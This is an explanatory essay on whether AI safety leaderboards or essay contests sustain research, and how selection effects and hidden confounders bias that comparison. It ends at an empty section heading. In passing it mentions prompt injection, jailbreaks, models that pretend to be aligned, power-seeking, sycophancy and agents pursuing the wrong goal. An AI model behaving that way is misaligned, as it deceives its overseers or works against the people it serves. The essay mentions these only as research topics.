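# Selection Effects in Comparing Leaderboards with Essay Contests in AI Safety Research

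## Leaderboards, essay contests and the conclusion drawn from comparing them

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether by accident or through misuse. Very few people work on some of its problems, and funders commonly use leaderboards and essay contests to attract more. A leaderboard ranks results on a standard test and is open to anyone, while an essay contest awards prizes for written ideas submitted by a deadline. Problems with a leaderboard seem to attract work for years, while those with an essay contest often get little attention after the organisers pay the winners. This pattern suggests that leaderboards work better, but the two methods aren't assigned to problems at random, and a problem that suits a leaderboard might have attracted years of work without one.

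### Benchmarks and leaderboards

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or data with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare methods on equal terms. MNIST, an early example from image recognition, consists of small grayscale pictures of handwritten digits. A program's score is the share of digits it names correctly in pictures held back for the test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the practice to DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, which adopted it in the late 1980s after years of grand promises had left its staff unsure whether AI was making any progress. Each benchmark uses one version of a problem, though most problems allow several. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) accordingly defines a task as "a particular specification of a problem".

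A leaderboard is a public, continuing ranking of methods or models by their score on a benchmark. Freiesleben and Zezulka count it as one of a benchmark's four parts, along with the learning problem, the dataset and the metric. Distinguishing benchmarks, leaderboards and challenges helps in judging what each contributes. *DataPerf* (Mazumder, Banbury and colleagues, 2022), which presents a suite of benchmarks on improving datasets, defines a leaderboard as a public summary of results and a challenge as a contest to top that leaderboard within a fixed time. When the challenge ends, the benchmark remains as its "key leave-behind" and the leaderboard stays open to new entries.

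RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a leaderboard for adversarial robustness, a safety problem that concerns whether an image classifier still gives the right answer when an attacker alters a picture too slightly for a person to notice. In its largest track, the attacker works on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and may shift each pixel value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. A model's robust accuracy is the share of images that it classifies correctly under every change the attacker is allowed to make. Nobody can compute this exactly for large models, so RobustBench runs AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks in which each is tried only on the images that the earlier ones failed to make the model misclassify. This score is an upper bound, because a better attack might cause more errors, so the organisers also accept evaluations from outsiders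 who design an attack against a particular model. They exclude some kinds of defence, such as classifiers with random steps, because standard attacks give misleadingly good scores on them.

RobustBench also offers the ranked models in a collection called the Model Zoo. The project's instructions, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, show how to load a model with one line of code and how to submit a new one.

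The top score in RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 track was 65.87 percent in an early copy of its site, from late 2020. The copy of the instructions lists 73.71 percent, for a model presented in 2024. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 robust models in four tracks, 98 of them in the main one. Those 98 date from 2018 to 2024. RobustBench opened in 2020, so some of them are older than the leaderboard and cannot have been made because of it. None is from 2025 or later, although the count was made in 2026. Researchers may have stopped sending models, or the maintainers may have stopped adding them.

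People still use the entries RobustBench collected. *Auto-ART* (2026), which presents a tool for automated robustness testing, took ten entries from a March 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard as its test set.

### Essay contests and shared artifacts

An essay contest invites written arguments or proposals by a deadline, and judges assess them. A contest for proposed algorithms also counts if nobody runs the algorithms, because the entries are still texts.

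The AI Alignment Prize is an example. AI alignment is the problem of giving highly capable AI systems goals that agree with human ones. Part of the difficulty is saying what that agreement would be and how to recognise it. *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017) offered $5,000, funded by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for publicly posted work that advanced understanding of the subject. Entries could be any length but had to contain novel ideas and first appear online between 3 November and 31 December 2017. The contest went on to run for four rounds, each with between $10,000 and $20,000 in prizes, according to the AI Alignment Forum's wiki page *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*.

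A shared artifact is something others can run or build on, such as a dataset, a test environment, a trained model or scoring code. AgentDojo, for example, is an environment for testing AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. It tests them against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material an agent reads, and includes 97 realistic tasks and more than 600 security test cases.

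AgentDojo also shows that the two formats can mix, because it won a first prize in SafeBench, a contest for new safety benchmarks. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, eight winners out of nearly a hundred submissions shared $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences. SafeBench had judges and prizes, like any essay contest, but it also produced code and data that anyone can download.

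Sustained research, the outcome at issue here, means work on the same question by people other than the organisers that continues for years after the launch. A place on a leaderboard is only one form it can take. Six years after RobustBench launched, Bunzel, who was not one of its founders, used its list to study how much ordinary accuracy models lose when they are made robust, and was not competing for a rank.

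### What a leaderboard bundles together

Set RobustBench beside the AI Alignment Prize and at least four differences appear, apart from the difference in subject.

RobustBench supplies models that other researchers can reuse. Croce and colleagues note that before it existed, people who invented new attacks commonly tested them on the same two publicly available models per dataset, and some attacks may have become overfitted to those models. RobustBench's Model Zoo gave them more than 80 models. An essay can be valuable for decades, and others can cite it or argue with it, but they cannot run it. Anyone who wants to build on a prize-winning essay usually has to design an experiment on its question first.

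A leaderboard supplies an agreed score. A researcher with a better defence can show the improvement with one number, obtained under the same attacks as everyone else's. In an essay contest, the standard is the judges' own judgement, so a researcher who has an idea two years after the deadline has no way to measure it against that standard.

Croce and colleagues also designed RobustBench to stay open. Two earlier robustness challenges, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2017 and 2018, had fixed deadlines, and the researchers object that such contests could capture only the best defences of the moment. But staying open does not by itself keep a project up to date. RobustML, a website in the same field, collected claims of robustness together with outside attempts to refute them. It ran no standard attack of its own and depended wholly on evaluations that volunteers sent in. Too few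 arrived, and by the time Croce and colleagues were writing, the site no longer gave a full picture of the state of the art.

The last item is **repeated chances of recognition**. Each new top entry on a leaderboard gives its team a publishable result, in a field that rewards beating the previous best, and the next team can start work the same day, whereas a contest recognises its winners once. The AI Alignment Prize drew fewer entries as its rounds went on. According to the Forum's wiki page, the organisers saw a lack of prestige and the time they had to spend on the contest as bottlenecks. Neither problem comes from the essay format, and a contest with a famous sponsor and paid staff might have avoided both.

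Leaderboards and essay contests differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which feature a funder should pay for. The features would also cost quite different amounts. If the artifact keeps people working, a dataset with scoring code would be enough, and nobody would need to maintain a ranking. If recognition keeps them working, a prestigious annual prize might achieve the same without any code. Permanence has a running cost, which *DataPerf* covers by placing its benchmarks under MLCommons, a nonprofit with more than 50 member organisations and academics behind it.

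### The tempting conclusion

One can still make a strong case for leaderboards. CASP, a recurring test of protein structure prediction, began in 1994, and thirty years later two of the people behind models that far outperformed earlier methods on it shared a Nobel Prize. Researchers still use RobustBench six years after its launch, while the AI Alignment Prize ended after its fourth round. Leaderboards also look financially attractive, because a funder pays to build and maintain the test, and outside teams then bring their own staff and computers year after year without another prize. *The Seismic Wavefield Common Task Framework* (2025), which proposes shared tests for earthquake science, calls mature platforms of this type "critical driving forces of innovation and progress" and advocates community-maintained leaderboards to sustain progress in other sciences. Applied to AI safety, the argument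 would be that funders should build leaderboards because they hold attention for years, unlike essay contests.

This advice mostly holds, with two qualifications. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) argues for such platforms but describes them as "fundamentally temporary", because methods improve until the test is too easy. That happened to MNIST, on which programs now reach about 99.87 percent accuracy. A funder could accept this, since several years of attention is a good result. Attention can also persist without bringing a solution. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write that robustness to small perturbations, which they call a "toy" problem, remains largely unsolved after a decade of effort. But even that would be an improvement for a funder whose problem has no researchers at all.

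The advice assumes that the leaderboard produced the attention, and RobustBench's own history gives some reason to doubt it. Researchers had already written more than 2,000 papers on adversarial robustness when the site opened, according to its front page. The leaderboard also didn't keep all of them working on the problem. Rando and colleagues describe a field that has shifted its focus to language models, where the problems are harder to define and to score. It is unlikely that researchers moved just because the test had become too easy, since scores in the main track were still well short of perfect when its newest models appeared.

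The history is compatible with RobustBench having had a large effect or hardly any. Without it, the field might have shrunk sooner or wasted more effort on defences that did not work.

### Two readings, and what a funder should do on each

The observation that leaderboard problems keep researchers longer has two readings.

On the causal reading, much of the later work would not have happened without the shared artifact. The artifact makes it easier to start, since a newcomer can download the data and scoring code instead of building them, and it provides an audience that already knows how to interpret the results.

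On the marker reading, the artifact is a sign that a problem was going to do well anyway. People tend to build benchmarks for questions that are already popular, or that are easy to score and promise quick progress, and these qualities also attract researchers for years. Without the artifact, most of the work would still have happened, perhaps on another dataset. The selection effect is the part of the observed difference that arises because different kinds of problems received different formats.

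Both readings predict the pattern that funders see, and both can be partly right. They differ on how much research the same problem would have had without the artifact. The extra work that the artifact causes on a problem is its marginal effect, which is what a funder pays for.

The research organisation FAR.AI held a workshop in Seoul in July 2026. Its report, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), records Adam Gleave of FAR.AI explaining why AI systems have improved so much faster in capability than in reliability. He said that reliability has no standard benchmarks, and that there are tests of how well a model writes code but none of how often it will delete a company's production database.

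If the causal reading is right, funders have an opportunity. Reliability research lacks a good test environment, which would attract researchers, and paying for one would be among the best uses of money in the field. But Gleave also gave reasons for the gap. Serious failures are so rare that even a year of testing reveals little, and nobody knows how to improve reliability predictably by adding data and computing power. On the marker reading, these problems keep researchers away, and a new benchmark would not remove them. The funder might then own a well-made dataset that hardly anyone uses, and would have done better to pay a few people directly to work out how to measure rare failures.

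The opposite mistake is also possible. A funder who dismisses every leaderboard as a mere marker may miss a cheap way to open up a neglected problem. Essay contests may also deserve a better reputation than they have. If a problem is so unclear that researchers would have dropped it under any format, the lack of follow-up work after the prizes is weak evidence against the contest.

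## How a safety problem comes to get a leaderboard or an essay contest

That defence of essay contests works only if organisers give them the unclear problems. Many people assume that problems that are easy to measure and to make progress on get benchmarks, while conceptual problems, where the main difficulty is to say what the question is and what would count as an answer, get essays. If so, comparing the two formats largely means comparing two kinds of problem. Most of what organisers have written supports this assumption, and so does a large review of existing benchmarks. But "easy to measure and to make progress on" covers more than one property, and several well-known problems got an unexpected format.

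### Measurable, tractable and popular

Measurability is how easily people can score success on a problem by an agreed rule. Tractability is how much progress researchers can expect from a given amount of effort. Existing popularity is how much research a problem attracts before it has a benchmark or contest. Any of these could keep researchers on a problem for years. Reviewers can quickly judge results on a measurable problem, people who keep working on a tractable one can expect progress, and a popular one already has supervisors, students and grants. Many problems have all three properties, so it is easy to mistake the effect of one for that of another.

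Adversarial robustness is easy to measure and hard to improve. RobustBench reduces it to one number, yet the top score in the site's main track has risen only slowly. Progress in ordinary image recognition doesn't seem to help. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested 63 image classifiers trained to resist attacks. The attack changed the pixels in small steps, each chosen to increase the classifier's error, within the same limit as RobustBench's main track. Classifiers with higher ordinary accuracy tended to do worse under attack. Robustness research therefore lasted for reasons other than easy progress. It may have helped that robustness is easy to measure and that the field was already large when RobustBench opened.

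A problem can also be popular without having a standard test. Many people were working on transparency, or understanding what happens inside a model, but Ren and colleagues left it out of their study because it had no well-established benchmarks.

### What organisers say about their choice

The organisers of the AI Alignment Awards, an essay contest launched in 2022, have explained why they chose that format. They offered prizes for work on two problems. One was goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. The other was corrigibility, meaning whether a system will let people correct it or switch it off. Some machine learning researchers objected that large prizes, subjective criteria and a panel of four judges from the small alignment community would look suspicious to established scientists.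 The organisers replied that they too preferred precise, quantifiable criteria, all else equal, but thought many core alignment problems, including these two, were not yet "sufficiently well-operationalized" to have them.

This is direct evidence of sorting by measurability, although the organisers were also defending themselves against criticism. In the same reply, they said they had not aimed the contest mainly at established machine learning researchers and were glad other groups were running contests on different questions for those researchers. An essay contest may therefore attract more newcomers, who have no laboratory or salary to support further work on the problem, and this could explain some of the silence after the prizes.

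In autumn 2022, a researcher at the research organisation Rethink Priorities spent about 16 hours assessing a hypothetical alignment prize worth tens of millions of dollars or more. The researcher concluded that such a prize needed a tractable question and a way for anyone who solved it to show clearly that they had. The approval of a handful of alignment researchers would not be enough, because outsiders could not tell in advance what might win. Successful prizes of this type have often been for engineering problems with an obvious endpoint, such as finding a ship's longitude. The researcher therefore advised against an enormous prize for philosophy or theory.

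Its author calls the work very preliminary and says later feedback made the idea look slightly worse. But if funders follow the advice, the biggest prizes will go to questions with checkable answers, and conceptual questions will get smaller contests with expert judges. Conceptual problems would then get less money and publicity, as well as a different format.

One example in the assessment also shows how easily people confuse measurability with tractability. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable funder that has since collapsed, had suggested several prize-worthy problems, including near-perfect robustness to adversarial images with no loss of average performance. Judges could check a solution to that problem in an afternoon, but nobody has come close to finding one.

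Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside give benchmark builders similar advice in the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, a guide drafted in 2022. Hendrycks directs the Center and has built several widely used benchmarks. The guide recommends a single overall score and a test large enough to detect a 1 percent improvement reliably, which usually means at least a few thousand examples. It also recommends that people not have to judge the results once the benchmark exists. Hendrycks and Woodside see a need for human judges as a sign that nobody has a well-formed idea of good performance. By that standard, any problem that needs an essay contest is not ready for a benchmark.

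They also recommend that the paper introducing a benchmark show that the problem is tractable, by including a trivial method and a modified one that does better. Scores should start low, because researchers who see 90 percent will assume little is left to do. When builders follow this advice, a problem gets a benchmark only after someone has made some progress on it. Some of the later research would then have been likely even without the benchmark, because others could already improve on the first successful method.

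The guide favours popular problems, but less openly. Hendrycks and Woodside tell builders to spend time in the community they want to serve, which assumes that such a community exists. They also suggest that if the internet holds no relevant data, the idea may not be very good, since it hasn't interested anyone enough to appear there. Rethink Priorities reports that participation in the Center's earlier prizes depended heavily on whether a topic belonged to mainstream research, and that it might therefore be wise to wait for a well-cited paper formalising the topic before offering a massive prize. Both pieces of advice come from the same organisation's experience, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. An organiser who follows them will choose problems that researchers already care about, whether for a benchmark or a prize.

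According to the Center for AI Safety's guide, most benchmark ideas are bad or not ready, and it is useful to keep several in mind in case a new advance makes one feasible. A problem that suits only an essay contest one year might therefore have a benchmark a few years later, even if nobody misjudged it at first.

### What people have built benchmarks for

Existing benchmarks look much as the advice would lead one to expect. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*. They searched the main machine learning, language processing and AI ethics venues, as well as preprints, for papers that mentioned "benchmark" together with a term such as "safety", "alignment", "fairness", "bias", "privacy" or "adversarial". They then read and coded the papers in batches. After 160 benchmarks they stopped finding new patterns, and they continued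 to 210 to make sure.

They classified the 210 benchmarks by whether researchers are aware of the risk each one tests and whether they understand it. Researchers both know about and understand the risks tested by 170 of them, such as toxic language or a fixed list of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules). Another 33 look for new forms of an expected failure, for example by generating fresh jailbreaks automatically. Five cover phenomena well documented elsewhere that safety testers tend to overlook, such as the drop in performance when conditions differ from those in training. Only two search for behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

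The scoring is also simple. The main result is a pass or failure rate in 166 benchmarks, and 186 use a fixed dataset. In 143, the model answers a single question with no follow-up. Yu and colleagues write that current benchmarks rely mostly on prepared prompts "optimized for ease of measurement". Much of this fits the assumption that measurable problems get benchmarks.

The review can't establish this, though, because it covers only problems that have a benchmark. One cannot learn how a university selects its students by studying only those it admitted. Causation may also run the other way. Toxic language is a well-understood risk partly because researchers have measured it with benchmarks for years, so some of the 170 may be in that group because of earlier benchmarks. The search terms probably affected the results too. They include "fairness", "bias" and "privacy" but not "honesty", "deception"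 or "corrigibility", so a paper on one of those last three would have entered the review only if its title or abstract also used a more general word. Yu and colleagues' method is reasonable for finding common weaknesses in benchmark design, which was their aim, but it gives only a rough estimate, probably too low, of the share of benchmarks that address a conceptual problem.

### Scores that rise when models improve

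Scores on a safety benchmark can also keep improving when nobody is working on its safety problem. To find how often this happens, Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They put the tests on a common scale and calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between the models, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then correlated the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent means that the two rankings are identical, and −100 percent means that one is the reverse of the other.

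Ren and colleagues scored every safety benchmark so that a higher number means a safer model. Some of their results were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Helpfulness in conversation | 78.7% |
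| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to harmful requests | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Resistance to repeating the user's view | −66.8% |

On average, two tests of general ability had a correlation of 67.5 percent with each other. The top four safety benchmarks in the table were about as closely tied to general ability as those tests were to one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in general ability as progress in safety.

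QuALITY is in the table because researchers have used it to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor doesn't fully understand. This problem is hard to define precisely, but a reading test with correct answers is easy to score. Higher scores on QuALITY largely reflect improvements in the models' reading ability, so a count of oversight research that included those results would mostly be counting work on reading.

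A developer who trains a larger model will probably also get a higher score on TruthfulQA without having done any work on truthfulness. Such gains make the problem look tractable, but they are weak evidence of what a safety researcher's effort would achieve. If developers publish the score with every new model, TruthfulQA will keep appearing in papers for years. A funder might mistake this for sustained research, but any test that developers found convenient to report would keep appearing too.

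Larger models don't automatically do better on adversarial robustness or sycophancy, so a team that improves its score on one of these has more likely worked on the problem. These leaderboards are better evidence that benchmarks hold researchers' attention than leaderboards where scores rise with model size.

The figures are dated. Ren and colleagues tested models of the Llama-3 generation, which newer systems have long since overtaken, and they warn that the relationship can change as models improve. Yu and colleagues cite the finding in 2026 as a reason to doubt what safety scores measure, but they did not repeat the measurement. A high correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad. If more capable models really do repeat fewer misconceptions, that particular problem is shrinking, and Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to consider working on something else in that case.

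### The exceptions

When the AI Alignment Awards made goal misgeneralisation the subject of an essay contest, there were already environments for studying it that anyone could run. Lauro Langosco, one of the contest's judges, was the lead author of the first paper on it. In the best-known example, an agent learns to play a video game in which a coin always lies at the far right of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often runs past it to the right-hand end. It can still play the game, but it has learned to reach the end of the level instead of the coin. A leaderboard could have ranked training methods by how often the agent took the coin.

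The organisers could fairly reply that this would have measured the wrong thing. Putting the coin in random places during training mostly removes the failure, and a team that did so would top the ranking without having learned how to prevent the problem when designers don't know what to vary. The environments made one instance of goal misgeneralisation measurable but didn't establish what would count as a general solution. But many benchmarks have this weakness, and people built them anyway. The organisers' choice of an essay contest therefore depended partly on how much they were willing to simplify the problem.

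Honesty and power-seeking both got benchmarks, although people still disagree about what it would mean for a language model to be honest or to seek power. MACHIAVELLI measures power-seeking by having a model play text-based adventure games and recording its choices. For honesty, researchers often use TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions meant to elicit popular errors. Ren and colleagues repeat the distinction that a statement is truthful if it agrees with the world and honest if it agrees with what the speaker believes. TruthfulQA can check only whether an answer is true, so it doesn't distinguish a model that lies from one that is mistaken. The benchmark therefore covers truthfulness, which is measurable, and leaves honesty about as hard to define as it was before.

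Substitutions like this are common. Only 79 of the 210 benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review, or 38 percent, base their definitions or measures explicitly on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. The builders of most of the others chose a scoring rule without one. People therefore partly create measurability through operationalisation, which means replacing a loosely stated question with one they can measure. Hendrycks and Woodside describe a procedure for this, in which the builder asks researchers what they mean by a vague concept, collects their phrases in a word cloud, and checks how many of the phrases a proposed benchmark would cover. Somebody could have used this procedure in 2022 to build a benchmark for corrigibility, though the benchmark might have been poor.

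Whether a problem gets a leaderboard or an essay contest may therefore depend as much on who takes it up as on what the problem is like. Ren and colleagues describe two traditions in safety research. Alignment theory starts from large-scale risks and derives research questions from them, while a more empirical tradition tries to fix the faults of existing systems. They call the first approach "counterproductive" as a guide to research. Hendrycks is one of their co-authors, so the case against alignment theory and the advice on benchmarks come partly from the same person. The judges of the AI Alignment Awards included well-known theorists. Each group may well have chosen its usual format, even for problems that could have had either.

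The number of exceptions to the pattern depends on what counts as conceptual. Yu and colleagues list all 210 benchmarks, which allows a rough count by name and subject. On a strict reading, about five (a little over 2 percent) address a disputed concept from alignment theory. These are MACHIAVELLI, TruthfulQA, Poser (which tests for models that only pretend to be aligned), SAD (which tests what a model knows about its own situation), and a collection that covers sycophancy and power-seeking. Adding the benchmarks that compare a model's moral judgements or values with people's brings the number to about a dozen, or just under 6 percent.

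The list also has more than thirty benchmarks for social bias, and there is no clear reason to exclude them. People have long disagreed about what fair treatment is, and Yu and colleagues point out that many of these harms depend on competing values and interests. With bias included, at least a fifth of the benchmarks concern something whose definition is disputed. Bias was also a prominent public issue, which may be why so many researchers measured it without waiting for agreement. If so, a conceptual problem can get a benchmark because it is popular, even when it is doubtful that anyone can measure it.

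There is no comparable list of essay contests. One of the two problems in the AI Alignment Awards already had runnable environments, but two problems are too few to calculate a meaningful percentage. The AI Alignment Prize accepted work on any part of alignment, so it can't be classed as measurable or conceptual.

Even the strict figure of 2 percent overstates how well the formats are sorted. It is the share of benchmarks that address a conceptual problem, but a funder needs to know the share of conceptual problems that have a benchmark. Alignment theory has only a modest number of well-known problems. If there were ten, and the five benchmarks each addressed a different one, half of the conceptual problems would have a benchmark even though 98 percent of benchmarks were about something else. Finding the real share would require a list of safety problems drawn up without regard to format,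 which neither the organisers nor Yu and colleagues provide.

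## How much of the difference selection can account for

Sorting measurable problems into leaderboards and conceptual ones into essay contests could account for anywhere from a little to almost all of the difference in later research. How much depends on how unevenly organisers assign the two formats across the two kinds of problem, and on how much research the problems would attract anyway. Simple algebra shows how these two factors combine, and how large a hidden difference between problems would have to be to explain away the apparent advantage of leaderboards.

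### Two outcomes for every problem

Statisticians usually frame such questions in terms of potential outcomes, meaning what would happen to the same case under each option. For each safety problem, let Y₁ be the number of papers a year that people other than the organisers would write on it some years after the launch of a leaderboard, and let Y₀ be the same number for an essay contest. The effect of the leaderboard on that problem is Y₁ − Y₀.

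Nobody can observe this effect for a single problem that got only one format. Corrigibility had an essay contest in 2022, so a researcher can count its Y₀ but can only guess its Y₁. The missing number is the counterfactual. A funder who compares the two formats is therefore comparing different problems:

observed difference = (mean Y₁ of leaderboard problems) − (mean Y₀ of essay problems)

To separate the effect from the selection, subtract the mean Y₀ of the leaderboard problems and add it back again. This is the work those problems would have attracted if they had got essay contests:

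observed difference = (mean Y₁ of leaderboard problems − mean Y₀ of leaderboard problems) + (mean Y₀ of leaderboard problems − mean Y₀ of essay problems)

The first bracketed part is the average effect on the problems that got leaderboards. The rest is the selection effect, which is how far the two groups would have differed if every problem had got an essay contest. *The Experimental Ideal*, a textbook chapter by the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, derives the same equation for patients who did and didn't go to hospital. The equation holds whatever the organisers' reasons were for choosing each format. Because they didn't draw lots, the selection effect can be any size. Drawing lots would have made it zero, apart from chance, by giving both groups the same mix of problems.

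Y₀ is the work a problem attracts with an essay contest, which may differ from what it would attract with no contest at all. Y₁ is the work it attracts with a whole leaderboard, including the ranking and the recognition. A funder choosing between the two formats needs to know the difference between Y₁ and Y₀. This difference equals the marginal effect of the shared artifact only if the ranking and the essay contest don't affect later work.

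### An invented example

Suppose there are 100 safety problems, 50 measurable and 50 conceptual, and that problems of the same kind are identical. All the numbers here are invented.

| Kind of problem | Problems with a leaderboard | Problems with an essay contest | Papers a year with a leaderboard | Papers a year with an essay contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable | 40 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Conceptual | 5 | 45 | 1.5 | 1 |

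The 45 leaderboard problems attract (40 × 10 + 5 × 1.5) / 45 = 9.06 papers a year on average. The 55 essay problems attract (10 × 8 + 45 × 1) / 55 = 2.27. The gap, calculated before rounding, is 6.78 papers a year, so leaderboards look about four times as good as essay contests.

With essay contests, the 45 leaderboard problems would have attracted an average of (40 × 8 + 5 × 1) / 45 = 7.22 papers a year each. The leaderboards therefore added 1.83 papers a year per problem, and selection accounts for the other 4.95 (73 percent of the gap). Every problem in the example benefits from a leaderboard, but a funder who attributed the whole gap to leaderboards would overestimate the benefit by a factor of 3.7.

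Even 1.83 may be too high for a funder who wants to build new leaderboards. It is the effect on problems that already have them, and the funder needs the effect on the other 55. Ten of those would each gain 2 papers a year and 45 would each gain half a paper, an average of 0.77. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook by the statistician Peng Ding, treats these two effects as separate quantities, along with the average effect on all the problems (1.25 in this example). The three differ because leaderboards help measurable problems more and organisers have mostly given leaderboards to those.

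A researcher who knows which problems are measurable can recover the true effects by comparing problems of the same type. Among measurable problems, those with leaderboards attract 10 papers a year and those with essay contests attract 8, so the effect is 2. Among conceptual problems, the figures are 1.5 and 1, so the effect is 0.5. Averaging these two effects over the 45 leaderboard problems gives 1.83 again.

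The method works here because measurability is the only thing that influences both the format and the later work. Ding calls this kind of assumption "fundamentally untestable", because it concerns counterfactual numbers that nobody observes. If organisers had given leaderboards to the measurable problems that were already most popular, those problems might have attracted 10 papers a year under either format. The observed numbers would still be 10 and 8, even though the leaderboards had no effect on those problems.

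### How strong a hidden difference would have to be

No researcher will have a complete list of the ways safety problems differ, but researchers can use a sensitivity analysis to work out how strong a missing difference would have to be to change the conclusion.

The approach became well known in the dispute over smoking. A large study in the 1950s found that smokers had 10.73 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both the smoking and the cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered in 1959 that such a gene would have to be at least 10.73 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and also multiply the risk of cancer by at least 10.73.

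Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, proved a stronger result that covers any hidden feature or combination of features. By their result, even a gene of that strength would leave smokers with at least 1.91 times the risk. The result also applies to counts, such as papers a year, and to the effect on the treated group, which here means the leaderboard problems.

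To apply it to the invented example, suppose the researcher has the averages for the two formats but doesn't know which problems are measurable. The bound depends on two numbers:

- The imbalance is how many times as common the hidden feature is among leaderboard problems as among essay problems. Of the leaderboard problems 40 in 45 are measurable, and of the essay problems 10 in 55, so the imbalance is 4.89.
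- The advantage is how many times as much work the feature brings when the format stays the same. Measurable problems attract 8 times as much work as conceptual ones with essay contests and 6.67 times as much with leaderboards. The method uses the larger figure, 8.

The bias is greatest when every leaderboard problem has the feature. Count the work on a problem without the feature as 1. The leaderboard problems would then attract 8 even if they had essay contests. With an imbalance of 4.89, a share of 1/4.89 of the essay problems (about 20 percent) would have the feature, and the average for the essay group would be 0.20 × 8 + 0.80 × 1, or 2.43. Dividing 8 by 2.43 gives 3.29. The general formula is:

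largest possible bias = (imbalance × advantage) / (imbalance + advantage − 1)

The observed ratio of the two averages is 9.06 / 2.27, or 3.98. Dividing it by 3.29 gives 1.21, so the leaderboards must have multiplied the work on their problems by at least that much. The true figure is 9.06 / 7.22, or 1.25. Ding and VanderWeele also give a bound in papers a year, which is 9.06 − 2.27 × 3.29, or 1.58, compared with a true effect of 1.83. The bound is close to the true value because the example is near the worst case, with measurable problems already making up 89 percent of the leaderboard group.

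In a real study nobody would know the imbalance or the advantage of a feature that nobody had measured. Ding and VanderWeele recommend a table covering a range of values, including extreme ones. With an observed ratio of 3.98, the lowest possible true ratios are:

| Imbalance | Advantage of 3 | Advantage of 8 | Advantage of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.66 | 2.24 | 2.09 |
| 5 | 1.86 | 1.20 | 0.96 |
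| 10 | 1.59 | 0.85 | 0.58 |

Where the figure is 1 or less, the hidden feature could account for the whole gap. For that to happen, the feature must be much more common among leaderboard problems, and problems that have it must attract much more work even without a leaderboard. If the feature is only twice as common among leaderboard problems, even a very large advantage in attracting work isn't enough.

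The method in *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) can give tighter bounds for a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether any outsider was still publishing on the problem after five years. It doesn't cover counts of papers.

### The E-value and its limits

The E-value reduces the table to one number. It is the size that the imbalance and the advantage would both have to reach, if they were equal, for a hidden feature to explain away the whole observed ratio. For an observed ratio R above 1, the formula is:

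E-value = R + √(R × (R − 1))

In the example this is 3.98 + √(3.98 × 2.98), or 7.43. For the smoking study it is 20.95.

An advantage above 7.43 is not enough to explain the gap if the feature's imbalance is too small. Measurability has an advantage of 8 in the example, but with an imbalance of only 4.89, it would need an advantage of about 17. Ding and VanderWeele give a similar case and prefer the full formula to the single number for this reason.

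The E-value is also not the probability that leaderboards work, and no standard threshold makes it good evidence. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, write that researchers must judge it against the outcome, the treatment and the features they have already accounted for. In medicine, it might be hard to imagine a single hidden factor that multiplies a risk by 7. Research topics differ far more than that in how much work they attract. Adversarial robustness was already a large field when RobustBench opened, and many of the problems given essay contests surely started with a small fraction of its papers. An E-value of 7.43 would therefore be weak evidence for leaderboards.

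Measurability, tractability and existing popularity may all matter at once, which would weaken the evidence further. VanderWeele and Mathur warn that when several important features are unmeasured, even a large E-value may provide little evidence of causation. In their view, if researchers know of three or four such features, the data probably can't support a reasonable estimate. A comparison of leaderboards with essay contests would be in about that position if it didn't measure any of the three features above.

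Suppose a researcher measures one of them and compares only measurable problems. The observed ratio falls to 10 / 8, or 1.25, and its E-value is 1.81. If the more popular measurable problems were twice as likely to be in the leaderboard group and attracted twice as much work, popularity could account for all of the remaining difference. This estimate is more accurate than the raw one, but weaker confounding could explain it away. The raw gap's E-value of 7.43 was high partly because selection had produced so much of the gap.

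Chance matters too, because few safety problems have had either format. VanderWeele and Mathur recommend a second E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. If the interval includes a ratio of 1, this E-value is 1, which means the data are compatible with no effect even without a hidden feature. The calculation also ignores errors in counting, such as including papers on leaderboard problems that only report a new model's score.

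### When no conceptual problem has a leaderboard

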